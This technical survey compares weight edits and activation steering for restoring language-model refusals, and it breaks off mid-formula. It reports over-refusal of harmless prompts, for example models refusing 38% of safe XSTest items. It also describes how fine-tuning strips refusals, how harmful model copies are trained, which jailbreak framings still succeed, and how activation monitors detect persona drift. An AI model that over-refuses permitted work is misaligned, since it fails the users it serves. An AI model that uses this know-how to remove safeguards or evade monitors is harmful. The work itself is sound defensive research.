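# Editing Weights or Steering Activations to Control Unsafe Behavior in Language Models

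## Two places to change a language model

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. It does this using two sets of numbers, called weights and activations. The weights, or parameters, are set during training, and the model then uses the same billions of values for every prompt. The model computes new activations for each prompt, and these last only until the answer is complete.

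A developer who wants a finished model to behave more safely can change either its parameters or its activations. A *weight edit* is a lasting change to the parameters, made by arithmetic or a closed-form formula rather than by ordinary training. *Activation steering* leaves the parameters alone and changes the activations while the model runs, usually by adding or scaling a direction (a pattern across many numbers). Both take far less compute than retraining. Researchers disagree about which works better, and even about how different the two are.

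### Inside a layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

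Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the token's running vector as a *residual stream*. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in:

```
token -> embedding -> stream
stream -> attention layer reads -> adds its output -> stream
stream -> MLP layer reads       -> adds its output -> stream
          (the same two steps in every block)
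stream -> unembedding -> scores for the next token
```

Each layer adds to the stream and never overwrites it, so the stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. An early layer's output stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. A single vector added halfway through the model can therefore affect every later layer.

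The reading and the writing are matrix multiplications. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put all of them in one form, which in simplified notation is

h = Wx + b

Here x is the input vector, W is the weight matrix, b is a fixed vector called the bias, and h is the output vector. An MLP layer has two such steps. The up-projection turns the stream's vector into a longer one, typically four times as long. A nonlinear function then acts on each entry, and the down-projection returns the result to the stream's length. Attention layers use the same form to compute their queries, keys, values and final output.

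Much of the argument about edits and steering concerns differences that already appear in a small example. Let x = (3, 1), let W have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), and let b be zero. Then h = Wx + b = (3, 2). Suppose the second entry of h should be 0. One can replace the 2 in W with a 0, set b to (0, −2), or leave both alone and subtract 2 from the second entry of h while the model runs. For this input, all three give (3, 0). For x = (3, 5), the change to W still gives (3, 0), but the change to b and the run-time subtraction both give (3, 8).

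### Refusal training and its leftovers

After pretraining, a language model has learned to continue text from a very large corpus, some of it unsafe, and it will often answer a harmful request as readily as any other. Developers correct this by *fine-tuning*, which means training the pretrained weights further on a smaller set of chosen examples. To teach the model to refuse, they include some examples that pair a harmful request with a polite refusal.

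Relatively few examples can teach a model to refuse harmful prompts. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, mixed 1,000 harmful prompts and matching refusals into 20,000 ordinary question-and-answer pairs. After training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 75%. But the models also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as "How to kill a python process". Lu and colleagues measured how strongly a training step on one prompt changes the model's response to another, and found that this effect was strong between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes throughout training. Teaching a model to refuse harmful prompts therefore also teaches it to refuse the look-alikes. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the statement of refusal from the reasons that follow it,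 and reports that training on the reasons alone produces fewer false refusals, with little loss of safety.

Developers also use *preference optimization*, which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to people's choices before the reinforcement learning begins. The method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) trains on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

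OpenAI has moved away from a strict choice between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows that its refusal-trained model o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same facts. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a partial but safe answer can earn credit and a plainly unsafe one earns nothing. Research on edits and steering still concentrates on refusal, partly because refusals are easy to count.

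Why not simply train again when something is wrong? Cost is the obvious answer. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, observe that vendors typically ship major versions once or twice a year, which leaves known safety gaps open in the meantime. (Their own remedy is a short learned prefix on the model's input, which changes neither the weights nor the activations directly.)

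Customers can also remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on their own data, which many companies allow for hosted models. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on between 100 and 1,000 harmful examples. Afterwards, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave safe responses to only 10 to 18% of harmful test prompts, and Qwen3.5-9B to 2 to 5%. A provider can hardly repeat all of alignment training for each customer, so there is interest in ready-made repairs such as a safety vector, which is a difference between two sets of weights that one adds back to the damaged model. Li and colleagues write that these repairs usually leave harmful behavior in place if they are weak and damage performance on the customer's task if they are strong.

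A better training method might make later repairs unnecessary, but nobody seems to have found one yet. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written-out safety reasoning, and preference optimization across three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. They wanted refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, does not reduce general capability, and can still be corrected with small targeted edits. None of the methods achieved all three.

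### Describing a change

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it, so that the layer computes h = Wx + BAx. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. With rank 4 on GPT-3, Hu and colleagues shrank the file that stores a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, one can add BA to W, and the model runs as fast as it did before fine-tuning.

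BA is a *low-rank* change, meaning that it acts along only a few directions. At rank one it has the form uvᵀ, which adds a multiple of the vector u to the output. That multiple is the dot product of the input with the vector v, so nothing else about the input affects the change.

*Singular value decomposition* rewrites any matrix as a sum of such rank-one pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest. The first few pieces give the main directions of the matrix. For example, *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) applies this decomposition to the difference between an aligned model's weights and the base model's, to find the directions in which alignment moved the weights most.

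*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their length. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Interpreting a value requires a baseline, because almost any two random directions in a high-dimensional space are close to perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is typically around 0.016 in size, so a value of 0.1 is small but still well above chance.

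### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding a direction to a model's activations only makes sense if directions mean something. In this literature, a *feature* is any property of a text that a model might register, such as being a question, being about dogs, or perhaps asking for something harmful. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces that wording to work from 2022. The standard illustration, from word vectors, is older. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", which suggests that the same vector leads from the male word to the female one in both pairs.

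The hypothesis has a strong version, in which all features a network uses are linear directions, and a weak version, in which some are. Lee and colleagues also describe a causal version for concepts that come in opposed pairs. In this version, the pairs share a subspace (a small set of directions and their combinations), a linear measurement can detect the concept, and adding a vector can change it.

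Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the idea a precise form by splitting it in two. *Linear representation* means that the activations f are a weighted sum,

f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the text and aᵢ is its direction. If this holds, adding c·a₁ to the activations raises the first feature by c and leaves the other strengths as they were. *Linear accessibility* means that for each feature there is a probe vector bᵢ whose inner product with f recovers zᵢ, up to a small error.

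The directions aᵢ and bᵢ need not be the same. To read a feature accurately, its probe only has to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' representation vectors. So a direction that detects harmful requests well is not necessarily the right one to push on. Garg and colleagues also prove that a layer can hold far more features than it has dimensions, provided only a few are active at a time. Holding this many causes some interference, where the presence of one feature slightly distorts the measurement of another.

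### Keeping score

*Refusal rate* is the share of requests that a model declines. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) measure it in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* on 100 harmful prompts, using a second language model to label each reply as refusal or compliance. *Attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. If every reply gets one of those two labels, the two rates add up to 100% for the same set of harmful prompts. Some researchers suppress refusal to learn how it works, and in their experiments a high attack success rate means that the intervention worked as intended.

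*Over-refusal* is the refusal of harmless requests. The usual test is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 safe prompts containing alarming words, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Its over-refusal rate was therefore 38%, or nearly 60% if partial refusals count. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts them, but other work may not.

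*Utility* is performance on ordinary tasks unrelated to the behavior being controlled. Ponkshe and colleagues measure it by accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Xu and colleagues use the word to mean only that the output is coherent and on topic.

No single one of these numbers is worth much alone. Take three invented models and give each 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless ones and 100 mathematics problems:

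| Invented model | Harmful requests refused | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 70 | 30% | 4 | 80 |
| After a decent correction | 95 | 5% | 9 | 78 |
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0% | 100 | 0 |

The last model has an attack success rate of zero, but nobody would want to use it. A model that produces only gibberish after a clumsy edit could score nearly as well, because gibberish doesn't help criminals.

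Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (r = −0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance, their term for producing unsafe content in response to a toxic prompt. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of benign prompts and produced unsafe content on 0.30% of toxic ones, while the rates for DeepSeek-R1-7B were 0.26% and 29.71%. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, at 0.80% and 0.16%, while Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of benign prompts and still produced unsafe content on 11.70% of toxic ones. So a correction does not have to increase wrongful refusals to make a model safer, although many do. Two automated judges in the audit agreed closely about over-refusal but much less about harmful compliance, which is a reason to distrust small differences in attack success rate between papers.

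### Three views and what divides them

One view is that developers should edit the weights, because the correction is then part of every copy of the model and needs no extra code at run time. Another is that they should steer the activations, because an operator can then strengthen, weaken or switch off the correction without changing the weights. A third is that the two methods partly overlap, because changing W or b also changes h, and developers can write some steering operations permanently into the weights, which is known as *embedded steering*.

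Which of these views looks best depends on four questions:

- Does safety correspond to a linear direction or subspace, in the weights or in the activations?
- How does a model encode refusal, and how does training put it there?
- What else does an intervention change, in capability, in over-refusal and in other safety behavior?
- Does the effect survive when someone fine-tunes the model again?

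## The case for editing the weights

Repairing a model by editing its weights produces an ordinary model file that is no larger and runs no slower than the original. In *SafeTune*, which describes a software library for comparing safety repairs, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) note that a steering repair exists only while the wrapped model is running. Anyone who copies the weights without the wrapper that applies the steering gets the unrepaired model.

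Editing a weight matrix also makes the correction depend on the input. If W becomes W + ΔW, the layer's output changes by ΔWx, which varies with x, as in the earlier example. A well-chosen edit could therefore greatly change a model's response to a harmful request while barely changing its response to a question about gardening.

The biggest attraction of editing weights is probably that an edit can be reused. Many models are fine-tuned from the same few base models, and those with the same base have the same layout of weights. Once someone has computed a correction for a base model, they can add it in seconds to any model fine-tuned from that base, without further training.

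### Task arithmetic

The practice of adding and subtracting changes in weights dates from 2022, when researchers introduced it as *task arithmetic*. Let θ stand for the full list of a model's weights. A *task vector* is the difference between the weights after and before fine-tuning on some task:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_original

One can then add a multiple of it to a model, to strengthen the behavior, or negate it, to weaken the behavior:

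θ_new = θ + λτ (adding)

θ_new = θ − λτ (negating)

The number λ sets the strength of the edit. In the original experiments, adding several task vectors to a model improved it on several tasks at once. When four tasks formed an analogy, "A is to B as C is to D", combining the vectors from three of them improved performance on the fourth without using any data from it.

For the first safety result, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic internet comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, a step called negation. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

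*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) cites earlier findings that networks on the path between two trained networks often stay accurate, especially when the two share part of their training. This is a little surprising, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so a point between two good sets of weights could easily be useless. Shared training is why the method works on sibling models but not on just any two models of the same size.

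### Making a safety vector

Bhardwaj and colleagues brought the idea to models that had lost their refusals through fine-tuning. Their method is RESTA, short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". It starts from a guess about what fine-tuning does to an aligned model:

θ_tuned = θ_aligned + (wanted change) − λδ

Here δ is the safety vector and λ is the unknown amount of safety that the customer's training removed. Adding γδ to the tuned model leaves an error of (γ − λ)δ. If γ equals λ, this restores exactly the safety that was lost and keeps the wanted change.

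In principle, the safety vector is the aligned model's weights minus the same model's weights before safety training. But RLHF and preference optimization train helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the difference would include both. The earlier weights also may not be public.

Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore work backwards. They fine-tune a copy of the aligned model on harmful questions with compliant answers, which weakens its safety and leaves its general usefulness mostly intact. The task vector of this harmful copy points away from safety, so they reverse its sign:

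δ = θ_aligned − θ_harmful

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) do the same, on the grounds that breaking a model's safety takes far less data than building it. Seth and colleagues instead train an already aligned model further on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, then subtract the starting weights from the result.

A toy model with four weights shows the arithmetic:

| | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ |
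|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Harmful copy | 2 | −1 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Safety vector (aligned minus harmful) | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Customer's fine-tuned model | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Repaired with γ = 0.5 | 3 | 1 | −0.2 | 5 |
| Repaired with γ = 1 | 3 | 2 | −0.4 | 5 |

Suppose that w₂ controls refusal. The customer's training raised w₁ and w₄ to learn the customer's task and, as a side effect, lowered w₂ from 1 to 0. Adding half the safety vector restores w₂ to 1 without changing w₁ or w₄. Adding the whole vector raises w₂ to 2, and the model might start refusing harmless requests. The repair also changes w₃, even though the customer's training didn't, because training the harmful copy had changed it.

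Developers cannot measure λ in a real model, so they find γ by trial and error. Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 throughout. When they varied γ on a model fine-tuned in Chinese, task performance stayed close to its original level until about γ = 1, by which point the model was about as safe as the aligned one.

### Results on Llama 2

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested RESTA on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They fine-tuned the model on five harmless datasets (general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, plus code and mathematics), once with LoRA and once by changing all the weights. They asked each resulting model 550 harmful questions from CatQA, a benchmark they had written, and had GPT-4 judge the answers.

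The original model gave unsafe answers to 2.2% of the questions. After LoRA fine-tuning, the average rose to 33.6%, and adding the safety vector reduced it to 13.2%. Full fine-tuning raised the rate to 22.2%, and the vector reduced it to 4.7%. Adding the vector slightly lowered scores on the customer's task, by an average of 2.4% with LoRA and 0.5% with full fine-tuning, relative to the unrepaired models.

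These figures are weakened because the harmful copy had trained on 100 CatQA questions. HarmfulQA is a fairer test because it covers a separate set of topics. On HarmfulQA, the repair cut unsafe answers from 18.2% to 5.9% with LoRA, and from 10.6% to 1.5%, the original model's level, with full fine-tuning. So the vector carried over to new topics, and one vector for each type of fine-tuning served all five datasets. But the LoRA repairs were incomplete. The coding model still answered 21% of the CatQA questions unsafely, and on a Vietnamese translation the average fell only from 54% to 27%.

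Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried setting a random 30% of the entries in the customer's task vector to zero before the repair and enlarging the rest to compensate. This lowered the LoRA average on CatQA only slightly, from 13.2% to 12.2%.

### What else the subtraction captures

The movement of w₃ in the toy example is a real problem. Training a harmful copy changes many things besides safety, such as the style and length of answers, and the safety vector contains all those changes with the sign reversed. In the worst case, the repair makes a model less safe.

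*ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case. The researchers applied RESTA and their own method, EnchTable, to three public models based on Llama-3-8B, for code, mathematics and medicine. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers on four sets of harmful questions, and accuracy on each model's own subject. The EnchTable figures are for a version that edits only MLP layers in the middle of the model.

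| Model | Unsafe, unrepaired | Unsafe, RESTA | Unsafe, EnchTable | Accuracy, unrepaired | Accuracy, RESTA | Accuracy, EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80.2% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 67.4% | 61.6% | 64.4% |
| Mathematics | 47.1% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 59.7% | 44.3% | 59.6% |
| Medicine | 8.3% | 23.3% | 0.2% | 73.7% | 61.7% | 73.8% |

On the medical model, plain subtraction nearly tripled the share of unsafe answers and also cost 12 points of accuracy.

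EnchTable differs from plain subtraction in how it makes the vector and how it adds it. To make the vector, Wu and colleagues train the harmful copy on a linearized version of the model. They replace the model's output f with its straight-line approximation around the aligned weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀)

The gradient ∇f measures how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. Under this linear approximation, the effects of two weight changes add up, whereas in the real network each change can alter the effect of the other. The hope is that the resulting vector contains less that will interfere with the customer's task. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) introduced the idea using models that combine images and text.

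Wu and colleagues then scale the safety vector to a fixed fraction of the overall size of the customer's task vector, one tenth by default. In each layer, they use singular value decomposition to find the main directions of both vectors, and compute a score s that grows with the overlap between them. They multiply the layer's share of the safety vector by e^(−s), so layers with more overlap receive less of it. On the code model, unsafe answers were rarest with the fraction at about 0.12 and became more common again above that, while accuracy fell steadily.

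An ablation study on the code model, using a version that edits only attention layers, suggests that neither linearization nor scaling works well alone. Together they reduced unsafe answers to 2.9%. The linearized vector without scaling left them at 80.6%, and scaling the vector from an ordinary harmful copy left them at 63.7%. The 80.6% result is odd because accuracy also stayed exactly the same as before the repair. Perhaps the linearized vector is so small that adding it unscaled does almost nothing. If so, the main purpose of scaling is to enlarge it.

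Results were less consistent on other model families. On a coding model based on Qwen2.5, EnchTable and RESTA left about the same rate of unsafe answers (5.4% and 5.6%), but EnchTable raised accuracy by 4 points while RESTA lowered it by 2. On a model based on Mistral, RESTA had almost no effect, while EnchTable cut unsafe answers from 65% to 15%. Wu and colleagues also tried prompts that disguise or argue for a harmful request. Role play and slang rarely worked on the repaired models, but misrepresenting the purpose of a request still worked 25% to 45% of the time on the code and mathematics models.

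Zhou and colleagues try to separate safety from everything else after the subtraction. Their method, Low-Rank Safety Subspace Fusion (LSSF), works as follows:

1. Run the aligned model on 128 harmful requests together with its own refusals, and record the outputs of each weight matrix.
2. Apply singular value decomposition to those outputs, to find the directions in which they vary most while the model is refusing.
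3. Keep the leading directions as the columns of a matrix U, and multiply the safety vector by UUᵀ. This removes every part of the vector that would push the outputs in some other direction.
4. Add what remains to the fine-tuned model.

Zhou and colleagues choose how many directions to keep for each matrix. They compute how widely the matrix's variation spreads across directions and keep enough directions to cover a set share of it, so they keep only a few when the variation is concentrated in those few. They also give the leading directions extra weight.

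In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested whether a safety vector carries unrelated changes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further on data about jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Refusals on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, rose from 87% to 98%, but the model's score on a set of hard reasoning problems fell from 68 to 20, and its score for following instructions fell from 82 to 35. They then took the safety vector, which is the difference between the new and original weights, kept only its leading directions, and added the result to the original model. The edited model refused 98% of the requests, and both scores were at or slightly above their original levels. Nearly all the damage had come from parts of the vector that the safety gain did not need. The experiment is weaker evidence that safety occupies its own subspace, an idea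 that Seth and colleagues describe as contested.

To test the repair, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two text classification tasks and on Chinese medical dialogues, with harmful examples mixed in. After training to classify Yahoo Answers questions, the Llama model refused only 4% of AdvBench requests. LSSF raised that to 100%, and classification accuracy rose from 63% to 64%. RESTA raised refusals to only 33%, and accuracy fell to 25%. On the medical dialogues, LSSF raised the Llama model's refusals from 11% to 99%, while its score for similarity to the reference answers fell from 0.44 to 0.42. With RESTA, that score fell to 0.18.

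The comparison puts RESTA at a disadvantage, however, because Zhou and colleagues added the safety vector at full strength, twice the setting that Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend. Some of RESTA's losses may come from overshooting, as when w₂ goes to 2 in the toy example. Even at full strength, RESTA did well on Qwen2.5, where it raised AdvBench refusals on the Yahoo task from 20% to 94% and reduced accuracy from 68% to 63%.

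*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) argues that no single fixed direction can repair every LoRA adapter (the pair of small matrices that LoRA trains). Its method still edits weights, but uses a learned "translator" to compute a separate correction for each adapter. Across models of up to 72 billion parameters and eight subject areas, this cut the average attack success rate from about 70% to 13% and kept about 88% of the adapters' specialist knowledge. A translator can also meet its safety target by making all the adapters nearly identical, which destroys their expertise, so the method includes a component that limits this collapse to the places that need it.

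### Averaging with the original model

The simplest weight edit needs no safety vector. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, take a weighted average of the model before and after the customer's fine-tuning:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_aligned + λθ_tuned

The same formula can be written as θ_tuned − (1 − λ)(θ_tuned − θ_aligned), so merging subtracts a fraction 1 − λ of the customer's own task vector. With λ = 0.5, the toy model becomes (2.5, 0.5, 0, 4.5). This reverses half of the damage to w₂, but also half of the useful changes to w₁ and w₄.

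Merging mostly didn't hurt performance on the customer's task. Farn and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on reasoning, medical advice, code and tool use. They chose λ by performance on the task, without looking at safety. Fine-tuning damaged safety most in the medical version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had an attack success rate of 30.1% on AdvBench. Merging reduced that rate to 0.3%, while the similarity of the model's answers to real doctors' replies went from 0.571 to 0.574. On the reasoning task, merging lowered the same model's attack success rate from 4.3% to 0.6% and raised its accuracy from 67.8% to 69.2%. Perhaps the fine-tuning had moved the weights further than the task required.

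Merging also recovered much of the ability to follow instructions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had lost in fine-tuning. But it helped little when fine-tuning had caused little harm. On a second set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tuned for tool use got slightly worse after merging, going from 8.1% to 9.4%. Farn and colleagues tested only harmless fine-tuning data and direct requests, so their results don't show whether merging would repair a model trained on harmful examples, as in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues.

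### The checkpoints a repair needs

All of these methods require more than the damaged model. Subtracting one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) from another requires every weight in one to have a counterpart in the other. Wu and colleagues' method requires both an aligned model with the same architecture as the customer's and the pretrained model from which the customer's was fine-tuned. Someone who has downloaded a fine-tuned model of unknown origin may have neither.

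This is less of an obstacle for those most likely to want a repair. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model already has the version it started from, and merging requires nothing else. A provider that hosts fine-tuning for customers has every checkpoint. EnchTable doesn't need the customer's training data, which the customer may not want to share.

The harmful copy is a more awkward requirement, because somebody has to train a model to comply with harmful requests and then keep it secure, which many companies will be reluctant to do. Wu and colleagues reply that this is a fairly small job, done once for each architecture, and that the resulting vector can be used on many models. Other methods need no harmful copy. Seth and colleagues get their vector from additional safety training, merging uses no safety vector, and *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned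 LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) writes the original model's refusal direction into the tuned weights.

A developer with the customer's data and a few hours of computing time could also retrain the model. Seth and colleagues compared the options on the same damaged models and tests. The table shows the average refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests. Retraining means repeating the customer's fine-tuning with a safeguard built in, and unlearning means training the finished model away from harmful answers.

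| Model and fine-tuning data | Before fine-tuning | Unrepaired | Safety vector | Retraining | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

When the damage was mild, the safety vector did best, and it took seconds. When the damage was moderate or severe, it recovered much of the loss but left the model's refusal rate below the original, while retraining and unlearning raised the rate above the original. Each figure comes from a single run, and the average excludes over-refusal. Seth and colleagues left steering out of the comparison because it produces no repaired checkpoint, so the results support weight edits as a quick substitute for retraining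 but cannot show that weight edits are better than steering.

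## The case for steering the activations

Activation steering requires only the finished model and some example prompts, whereas repairing the weights requires a second checkpoint, and often a deliberately harmful copy of the model. To steer the model, a developer runs the prompts through it, computes a direction from the activations, and adds a multiple of that direction to the activations whenever the model answers a request.

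In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that an operator can apply, adjust or remove steering immediately because it needs no retraining. They recommend changing the weights when a new behavior should be permanent and apply everywhere, and steering when it should be temporary or depend on the context.

Whether a model should refuse often depends on the context. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* that medical advice might be harmful in some situations but is essential in a medical chatbot. A provider could serve a general assistant and a medical one from the same weights by adjusting the steering strength for each request. If it edited the weights instead, it would need a separate copy of the model, or at least a separate adapter, for each policy.

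Steering also takes little time and compute to prepare. In *Steer2Adapt*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) computed each direction in under five minutes on a single GPU, for models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. A direction from one model won't generally suit another, but a developer can quickly recompute it after every update. The developer may also have to find a good layer and strength again, which takes longer. Most of the experiments by Lee, Padhi and colleagues take less than an hour to repeat, and the search for good settings is the slowest part.

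### From prompts to a direction

The usual way to find a direction is the *difference in means*:

1. Collect two sets of prompts that differ in the behavior of interest, such as requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers. (Many researchers use harmful and harmless requests instead, which comes to nearly the same thing in a well-aligned model.)
2. Run every prompt through the model and record the activations at its last token, in each layer.
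3. In each layer, average the activations over each set and subtract one average from the other.
4. Choose the layer or layers at which to steer.
5. Choose the strength.

For a single layer, step 3 is

r = (average of h over refused prompts) − (average of h over answered prompts)

Suppose the activations have only two entries. Two refused prompts give (1, 5) and (3, 3), and two answered ones give (1, 1) and (3, −1). The averages are (2, 4) and (2, 0), so their difference is r = (0, 4). The first entry varies from prompt to prompt, but it varies the same way in both sets, so it cancels out.

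Any consistent difference between the two sets will end up in r, even if it has nothing to do with refusal. If all the refused prompts were about weapons, the direction would partly represent weapons. Safety vectors have the same problem, but here better prompts can reduce it with little effort. Lee, Padhi and colleagues took 100 harmless instructions, such as "Explain dark matter", and followed each with the opening words of 100 typical refusals or 100 typical answers. This produced 10,000 pairs, with the same request in both prompts of each pair. They then used the direction of greatest variation in these activations, which is closely related to the difference in means.

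One way to choose layers is to try them by hand, as Lee, Padhi and colleagues did for their refusal vector. They found that most models represent refusal at similar depths. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) automate the choice in *In-Distribution Steering*. They test how well each layer's direction separates the two sets of prompts it came from, and steer only in the layers where it separates them well.

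The basic idea is older than its use for safety. Ostermann and colleagues trace it to work on image generators and to a 2017 language model with a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose value researchers could fix to make the text more positive or negative. In 2023, *activation addition* used the difference in activations between just two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". In the same year, Zou and colleagues introduced the term *representation engineering* for the wider practice of reading and controlling a model through directions in its activations. *Contrastive activation addition* then averaged the difference over many pairs of examples, which made the directions more reliable. It is now a standard baseline for newer methods.

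### Adding, scaling and setting a floor

Let u be the direction r shortened to length 1. The dot product h·u then measures how far the activation h already points along it. There are three common ways to steer:

h′ = h + αr (adding)

h′ = h + (β − 1)(h·u)u (scaling)

h′ = h + max(0, τ − h·u)u (setting a floor)

Adding moves every activation by the same amount. Scaling multiplies the component that is already there by β, so β = 2 doubles it and β = 0 removes it, which is ablation. A floor raises the component to τ if it is below τ and otherwise does nothing. In the toy example, u = (0, 1). With α = 0.5, β = 2 and τ = 3, the results are:

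| Original activation | Adding | Scaling | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (3, 2) | (3, 0) | (3, 3) |
| (3, 2) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (3, 3) |
| (3, 4) | (3, 6) | (3, 8) | (3, 4) |

Scaling cannot help with a harmful request whose activation has no component along u, as in the first row. Adding helps in that case, but it also increases the third activation, which was already high. All of these methods have no effect if applied too weakly and make the text incoherent if applied too strongly.

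### One direction for watching and for control

An operator can also use the direction to monitor the model, tracking h·u through a conversation, and intervene only when the value leaves its normal range. A weight edit alone does not provide this measurement.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the axis as another difference in means, the average activation when a model answers as its usual assistant self minus the average when it plays other roles. The models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing. They drifted far from it, without any jailbreak attempt, when a simulated user worked through emotional problems or discussed whether AI is self-aware.

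This drift is a moderately good warning sign of harmful answers. The researchers wrote 2,750 opening turns for Qwen 3 32B, many of which asked it to play a role, and followed each with harmful questions. The further the first answer lay from the assistant end, the more often the model later answered harmfully, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role also mattered, since "demon" led to more harmful answers than "angel" even though the two were about equally far from the assistant.

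To control the models, the researchers set a floor at roughly the assistant's average position, in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, while scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. But these jailbreaks had worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so many still worked after the reduction. The researchers also used these same tests to choose the layers and the floor, so results on new prompts might be slightly worse.

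### Steering only when it is needed

The obvious objection to steering is that it affects harmless requests as much as harmful ones. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a refusal vector was added to every prompt on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model resisted all of the jailbreaks tested, but the share of safe XSTest prompts it answered fell from 92% to 4%.

The main reply is to apply the vector conditionally. In conditional activation steering (CAST), Lee, Padhi and colleagues compute a second direction, the *condition vector* c, from harmful and harmless prompts. A switch g then compares the activation with c:

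h′ = h + g(h)·αv

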